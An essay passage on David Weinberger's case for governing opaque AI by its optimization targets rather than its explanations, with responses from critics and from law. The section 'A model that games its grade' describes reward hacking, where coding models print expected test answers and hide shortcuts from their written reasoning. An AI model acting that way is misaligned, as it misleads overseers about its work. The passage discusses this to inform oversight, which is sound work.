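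The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the care was so good that they died less often than other patients. The model had learned asthmatics' risk with that treatment, but the hospital needed to know their risk without it. If, for example, 5% of them die in intensive care and 25% would die at home, a model that learns the 5% figure will class them as low risk and recommend sending them home.

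Testing the model on old records would not expose this error, because the asthmatics in those records had also received intensive care. Accuracy on past patients is good evidence of accuracy on future patients only if doctors keep treating them the same way, and the project was meant to change how doctors treated them. A randomized trial, the medical equivalent of an A/B test, could expose the error, but no hospital could ethically choose asthmatics at random to send home.

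The researchers knew how to correct the neural networks for asthma, but rejected the networks because they could not tell what other patterns of the same kind the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also receive especially aggressive care.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a model that people can read. It adds up separate scores for each of 46 factors and for ten pairs of factors, and a doctor can view each one as a graph. The model scored 0.858, slightly above two opaque methods at 0.846 and 0.849. It showed the asthma pattern again and also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. A doctor who spots such a pattern can delete the part of the model that produces it. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) adds that the unrepaired model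 would suit a health insurer, which only needs to know how patients fare under existing care.

Weinberger calls interpretability a powerful weapon against such faults, so he has no reason to object to a readable model. He also recommends counterfactual tests. Changing "asthma" to "no asthma" in a patient's file would have revealed the strange rule, but only to someone who already suspected that the model handled asthma wrongly. The case also complicates his picture of models that learn from the world, because the rule appeared to describe lungs but reflected an admissions policy.

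### Intellectual debt

Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor and co-founder of the Berkman Klein Center, described a further problem, which he calls intellectual debt, in "The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking", a 2019 essay for *The New Yorker*. People who accept an answer without a theory still need to explain it, and until they do, they cannot tell when it will fail. Aspirin, one of Weinberger's favourite cases, is a fairly harmless example.

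Zittrain worries more about debts that pile up and interact. Doctors who know how two drugs work can often foresee that the combination will be dangerous. Otherwise someone has to test it, and 100 drugs make 4,950 pairs. Zittrain's example is an ordinary biology book whose cheapest copy on Amazon in 2011 cost $1.7 million. One seller's program kept its price just below a rival's, while the rival's program charged about 1.27 times the first seller's price. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, which is enough to take a $50 book past $1.7 million in 44 rounds. Both rules were simple, and testing either on its own would have found nothing wrong. Opaque models that respond to one another would be much harder to check.

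Weinberger expected part of this, predicting that models would become harder to explain as they used one another's outputs. He also thinks feedback can be useful. A navigation app may learn that Route 128 jams at four o'clock and send drivers elsewhere, easing the jam. In general, he thinks people will accept a model with a good record and demand a better record when the stakes are higher. This standard is sensible for one model in stable conditions, but every new model that acts on other models' outputs changes the conditions that produced their records.

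### Who benefits from mystery

Campolo and Crawford (2020) use the title of their paper, *Enchanted Determinism*, to describe talk that presents deep learning as magical and beyond present science, yet uncannily accurate about people. They argue that this talk protects the companies that build the systems. The supposed accuracy justifies using a system, and if it does harm, the supposed mystery lets its makers say that nobody could have known.

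Campolo and Crawford's main example is a 2018 study in which two Stanford researchers trained a model to guess sexual orientation from photographs on a dating site. The model was right for 81% of the men and 71% of the women, while human judges were right for 61% and 54%. The researchers concluded that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can interpret. Campolo and Crawford argue that the success rate replaced any real explanation of the cause and drew attention away from whether anyone should make such judgements from a face.

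They do not mention Weinberger, but some of his language fits their description. In *Everyday Chaos* he reports that experts called the play of Google's Go program "alien", and asks whether that isn't literally true. He would reply that he finds the mystery in the world, not in the machine. He also insists that people choose the data and the goals, that models tend toward bias when left alone, and that people should supervise them.

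Attributing the mystery to the world may protect a model's makers even better, however. Weinberger observes that when people call something an accident, they usually stop trying to assign responsibility for it. If a model's errors belong to the Kingdom of Accidents, a company can call a wrongly refused loan an accident too. He therefore needs a way to hold the makers responsible that does not depend on explaining the model, and he looks for it in the goals they set.

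## Holding an unexplainable system to account

To hold a system to account, people must be able to detect the harm it does, assign responsibility for that harm and obtain a remedy. In January 2018, Weinberger proposed that society should hold unexplainable systems to account mainly by deciding what they are for. A report he had co-signed shortly before gave explanations a larger role.

### Explanations without opening the model

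*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) came from a ten-member working group at the Berkman Klein Center that included legal scholars, computer scientists and Weinberger. It starts from what people want when they demand an explanation from another person. Usually they want to know which factors mattered most, whether changing one of them would have changed the decision, or why two similar cases were decided differently.

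People question loan officers about their decisions without asking how their brains work, and the group argued that a counterfactual test can often answer the same questions about a model. To find out whether race influenced a refusal, bank staff enter the application again with only the race changed. If the outcome changes, that is enough for legal purposes, without further detail about how the model works.

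The working group also suggested building a separate program to explain the model. For an application *x*, the model makes a prediction *ŷ*, and the explaining program uses a rule that people can read to make its own prediction *ỹ*. The explanation is faithful if *ỹ* equals *ŷ* both for *x* and for slightly altered versions of *x*. Auditors can check this on thousands of applications and count the disagreements. A regulator could then demand faithful explanations for a certain share of decisions and let the model use more complicated logic for the rest.

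Counterfactual tests have limits. A model that never receives an applicant's race can often infer it from other data, such as her shopping habits, so the tester has no single entry to change. The bank has to record race to look for such stand-ins, and the group wanted the law to allow this only for testing. Systems that analyze faces are harder to test because the tester needs a second face that differs only in gender.

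The group did not want explanations everywhere, since they take money and effort to produce. Nobody needs a toaster to explain why the bread is ready. American law already varies in what it asks of people: a judge must explain a criminal sentence, but nobody can make jurors explain why they believed a witness. For the time being, the group recommended requiring an explanation from an AI system wherever the law would require one from a person. It compared explanation with two other tools:

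| Tool | Works best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The goal is unclear or the inputs may be wrong | Costs effort, and may rule out an accurate but complicated model |
| Statistical evidence of overall performance | People can define the desired outcome completely and can wait to count some failures | Cannot settle who was to blame for one decision |
| Theoretical guarantee, such as a proof that encryption is secure | People can state both problem and solution formally | Rarely available in real settings |

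### Goals instead of reasons

Weinberger set out his own position in "Optimization over Explanation" and in a shorter version for *Wired*. According to Quartz, he argued that machine learning models work well because they use more variables than people can follow, so simplifying them enough to explain would defeat the purpose of using them. He wanted public debate to focus on each system's optimization target, the measurable result its makers build it to maximize or minimize. People can argue about whether a self-driving car should favour speed or safety without knowing anything about neural networks. Once they have decided, through regulation or public pressure, companies can build to that target.

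In RTInsights' *Cracking Open AI's "Black Box" Versus Keeping the Lid Shut*, Weinberger imagined that self-driving cars reduced road deaths from 40,000 a year to 5,000, but that a rule requiring every car to be explainable raised them to 12,000. He asked whether people would sacrifice 5,000 lives a year for that. By his own figures the rule would lead to 7,000 more deaths a year, which makes his point stronger. But he invented the figures, and he assumed that requiring explanations makes systems less accurate, which several of his critics deny.

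Weinberger and the working group agree that requiring explanations has drawbacks and that people can learn a lot by testing a system from outside, but they differ over where to begin. The group's rule would not let a bank that has to explain its refusals escape that duty by buying an opaque model. Weinberger would begin with the system's objective and judge the system by its results. He therefore relies mostly on statistical evidence, which the group thought unsuitable where nobody can fully specify the objective in advance.

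His approach could work well for some harms if lawmakers combined it with strict liability. Under this rule, which the working group describes, a manufacturer pays for injuries from a badly designed product whatever its reasons for the design. A pedestrian hit by a driverless car knows that she is hurt and whose car hit her. If the company is strictly liable, she does not need to know what happened inside the model to be compensated. But a woman who is refused a bank loan cannot tell whether the refusal was a mistake, so she needs an explanation to find out whether she was wronged.

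### A better total and a worse result for some

An invented example shows how much the wording of the target matters. A hospital must choose between two models that screen for a disease. Of 10,000 patients who have it, 2,000 belong to a minority.

| | Explainable model misses | Opaque model misses |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (8,000 patients) | 240 (3%) | 100 (1.25%) |
| Minority (2,000 patients) | 60 (3%) | 100 (5%) |
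| Everyone | 300 (3%) | 200 (2%) |

If the target is to miss as few patients as possible, the hospital will choose the opaque model, which finds 100 more sick people but leaves 40 more minority patients undiagnosed. The hospital could add a condition that the model may miss no more than 3% of either group. It might meet this condition by having the model flag minority patients at a lower estimated risk, though this would cause more false alarms among healthy people. Nobody would have to understand the model's weights. This is Weinberger's method at its best, and he noted in his 2023 paper that developers can adjust a model's settings to get fairer results without knowing how the adjustment works.

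The hospital can set that condition only if it has recorded who belongs to the minority and thought to compare the groups. Weinberger had acknowledged this kind of problem in *Indistinguishable from prejudice* (Weinberger, 2017), a blog post from eight months before his proposal. Developers can correct a hiring model that recommends only white men, he wrote, because the bias is easy to measure. Where bias is harder to measure, people may rely on biased results without knowing it. He asked whether anyone was counting how many books by people of colour Amazon recommends. In a footnote he suggested that people might not mind hidden bias in a model that evaluates tax laws if the resulting law treated taxpayers fairly. He was already judging the model by its results, but someone would still have to measure whether the law was fair.

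Even with the data, people have to decide what fairness means. In *Five types of AI fairness* (2018), Weinberger wrote that fairness had been a useful idea because it was vague enough to let people be guided by intuition, and that machine learning would force them to be specific. He expected "a big mess" but thought people would become better at being fair. His 2019 article for Harvard Business Review, *How Machine Learning Pushes Us to Define Fairness*, gives the example of two children who receive different numbers of cookies. That is unfair unless a relevant difference between them justifies it, and people disagree about which differences are relevant.

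The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Where fairness ends* applies the question to mortgages. A fair lender might be expected to give women a share of the loans that matches their share of the applicants, or to approve men and women who are equally likely to repay. Even a perfect model may be unable to do both. Suppose 700 men and 300 women apply, and 350 of the men but only 90 of the women would repay. A model that approves exactly those 440 people gives women about 20% of the loans, although they made 30% of the applications. To reach 30% while still approving the 350 men, the lender must approve 150 women, 60 of whom will default. Default can ruin a borrower, so the extra loans might not help the women who receive them.

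Weinberger is right that people can debate a model's optimization targets without looking inside the model, and that they should. But his phrase "we as a society" doesn't specify who gets to take part. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that both counterfactual explanations and transparency create problematic relationships of dependence among AI experts, officials and the public. Optimization targets could easily do the same if experts draft them in terms of error rates that few citizens know how to interpret.

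### Does an explanation cost accuracy?

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London defended a position close to Weinberger's for medicine. He too cited aspirin, and he thought patients care more about whether a treatment works than why. He called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit to patients makes up for the lost accuracy. But he would let hospitals use an opaque model only for the specific task it was tested on, which would rule out using the pneumonia model to decide whom to send home.

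Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that an accurate model helps patients only if doctors use it well. People are more likely to reject advice from an algorithm they find opaque, even if it has performed well before. Suppose an opaque model detects 900 of 1,000 cancers and doctors act on 60% of its correct warnings, so 540 patients get treatment. If a readable model detected only 850 but doctors acted on 80% of its correct warnings, 680 patients would get treatment. These numbers are also invented, and a hospital would need a trial to learn which model does better. The trial should measure patients' health, because a target based only on the model's accuracy would miss this difference.

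The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin denies that developers usually have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. As Hatherley and colleagues recount, she argued in 2019 that readable models can generally match neural networks when the data consist of meaningful entries such as age or blood pressure. People who understand a model can also spot faults in the data and improve the next version, so interpretability sometimes increases accuracy. She would keep opaque models out of high-stakes decisions unless their makers show that no readable model does as well. Her argument is strongest for credit and medical records, where the pneumonia study and FICO's tests support it. It is weaker for images and language, although she points to successful readable designs for images. A burden of proof like hers would fit Weinberger's scheme, because developers would have to demonstrate the trade-off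 before the public accepts it.

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, rejects the excuse that nobody could have foreseen a model's harms. He grants that the mechanisms of machine learning models are hard to understand. But whoever deploys a model has decided that it is fit for some purpose, and others can demand the evidence for that decision. A lender might find, for example, that well-dressed applicants repay more often. Nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, so a competent review would reject a model that relied on them. Kroll calls it malpractice to deploy an inadequate system, and he thinks that treating its harms as unforeseeable excuses them in advance.

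Like Weinberger, Kroll would examine a system's design goals and results, and he rejects an individual right to explanation as the remedy, partly because it would not address unfairness between groups. But Weinberger's talk of accidents leaves room for people to avoid responsibility for what a system does, and Kroll rules this out. Cofone, in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, describes a case where this matters. The American company naviHealth used a program, nH Predict, to estimate how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. The company called it a support tool, but the news site STAT found that managers had told staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of its predictions. Patients lost coverage for care that their own doctors considered necessary. Because the managers had chosen that target, anyone could hold them responsible for it without understanding the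 program.

In *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, the sociologist Elena Esposito (2023) quotes Weinberger's warning that demanding explanations could mean making AI "artificially stupid". She replies that he conflates explanation with transparency. People explain themselves by giving an account that the listener can understand, question and challenge, without revealing what happened in their brains. A program can give this kind of account of a model's output after the model has produced it, so the model need not become any simpler.

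This is a good answer to Weinberger, and his own working group gave much of it in 2017. But Esposito goes further than the group by accepting that the information in an explanation will mostly differ from what the machine used. An applicant might then get a clear and persuasive account of the wrong factors. The group's test of faithfulness guards against this by checking the explanation against the model's behaviour on altered applications.

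### A good average and a closed road

Driverless cars were among Weinberger's favourite examples. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, now reports far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have, so its cars do very well when judged against a target of reducing injuries.

Suppose several of a company's cars drive into a construction closure on a freeway, and one tries to get around police cars holding back traffic. Nobody is hurt, so the injury figures don't get worse, but the state bars the cars from freeways.

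The state could be right to act even if the average injury rate is low. A low rate over millions of ordinary miles is weak evidence of how a car will behave at the next road closure, where workers may be standing in the lane. Officials could see that the behaviour was dangerous without an explanation, which favours Weinberger's view. But a target of fewer injuries does not cover road closures or police instructions specifically, and the working group identified this difficulty with objectives that nobody can fully specify. Regulators would also want to know why the cars had failed before judging whether they were ready to return. A car that misread the cones needs a different repair from one that recognized the closure and drove on. *Quartz* made a similar exception in 2018 for failures such as a lost satellite, which engineers need to understand individually.

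### A model that games its grade

Weinberger's proposal also assumes that a system will pursue the target its makers have set. Developers train language models partly by grading their answers and adjusting the models' weights to make highly graded answers more likely. They might grade a coding model on whether its program passes a set of tests. The program could pass by solving the problem, or by recognizing the tests and printing the expected answers. Developers have caught models cheating this way and call it reward hacking.

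In such a case, the figures for the official target are wrong in a way that makes the results look excellent. A regulator who wants to govern by results therefore needs tests that played no part in training, and must keep changing them. Asking the model for its reasons is an unreliable substitute. Researchers have found that when developers penalize a model for discussing shortcuts in its written reasoning, it can learn to take the shortcuts without mentioning them. Tools for examining a model's internal workings are incomplete, but they could catch some of what the grades and the written reasons don't show.

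### A refused phone contract

European law has moved closer to the 2017 report than to Weinberger's proposal. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company fully automates an important decision about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment.

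The court held that the agency must explain to the applicant, in terms she could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Handing over a complicated formula would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. An agency can run this kind of counterfactual test on an opaque model. If the agency claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the applicant may see.

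Article 86 of the EU's AI Act extends the idea to decisions that a person makes with the help of certain high-risk systems, including many that assess creditworthiness. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision may ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Article 86 was to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems, on which it depends, until as late as December 2027. The Commission has also abandoned a proposal, which Esposito discussed, to make it easier for victims of opaque systems to prove in court what caused their injuries. European law therefore does more to help people learn why a system affected them than to help them get compensation.

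### People in the flow

In *Humans in Loops, Flows, and Dialogues*, his March 2026 column for *KMWorld*, Weinberger turns to how people might work out their goals while using a system. He imagines a family asking an AI what to see in Mexico City. It suggests eight sites, then replaces four when the parents mention that their children are 10, 7 and 4. The plan changes again when they add that the youngest hates crowds and the eldest likes science fiction. Weinberger calls this being "in the flow", as opposed to "in the loop", where a person only checks the machine's answers. He still considers a specialist's check on an AI diagnosis immensely valuable.

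The column offers a partial answer to the problem of incomplete targets, since the parents discover what they want as they go. This works because they will live with the result and can reject a bad suggestion. The woman who was refused a phone contract had no such exchange with the credit agency's system. When someone else sets the target, as in her case, the right to contest the outcome matters more than a better dialogue between the company and its software.

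Weinberger discussed the wider dangers of AI in a Plutopia News Network podcast, *David Weinberger on AI* (10 February 2026). The hosts list false statements, bias, corporate power and energy use as the major dangers he weighed. He said he was less concerned about AI becoming conscious and hostile, but that he might be wrong. He also said he could not evaluate the risk that AI would take over without malice. Knowledgeable people had told him of scenarios in which a system instructed to do only what is good for humans reaches "very bad conclusions" about what that is. Governing such a system by its optimization target would not be enough to stop it, even though the target is admirable.
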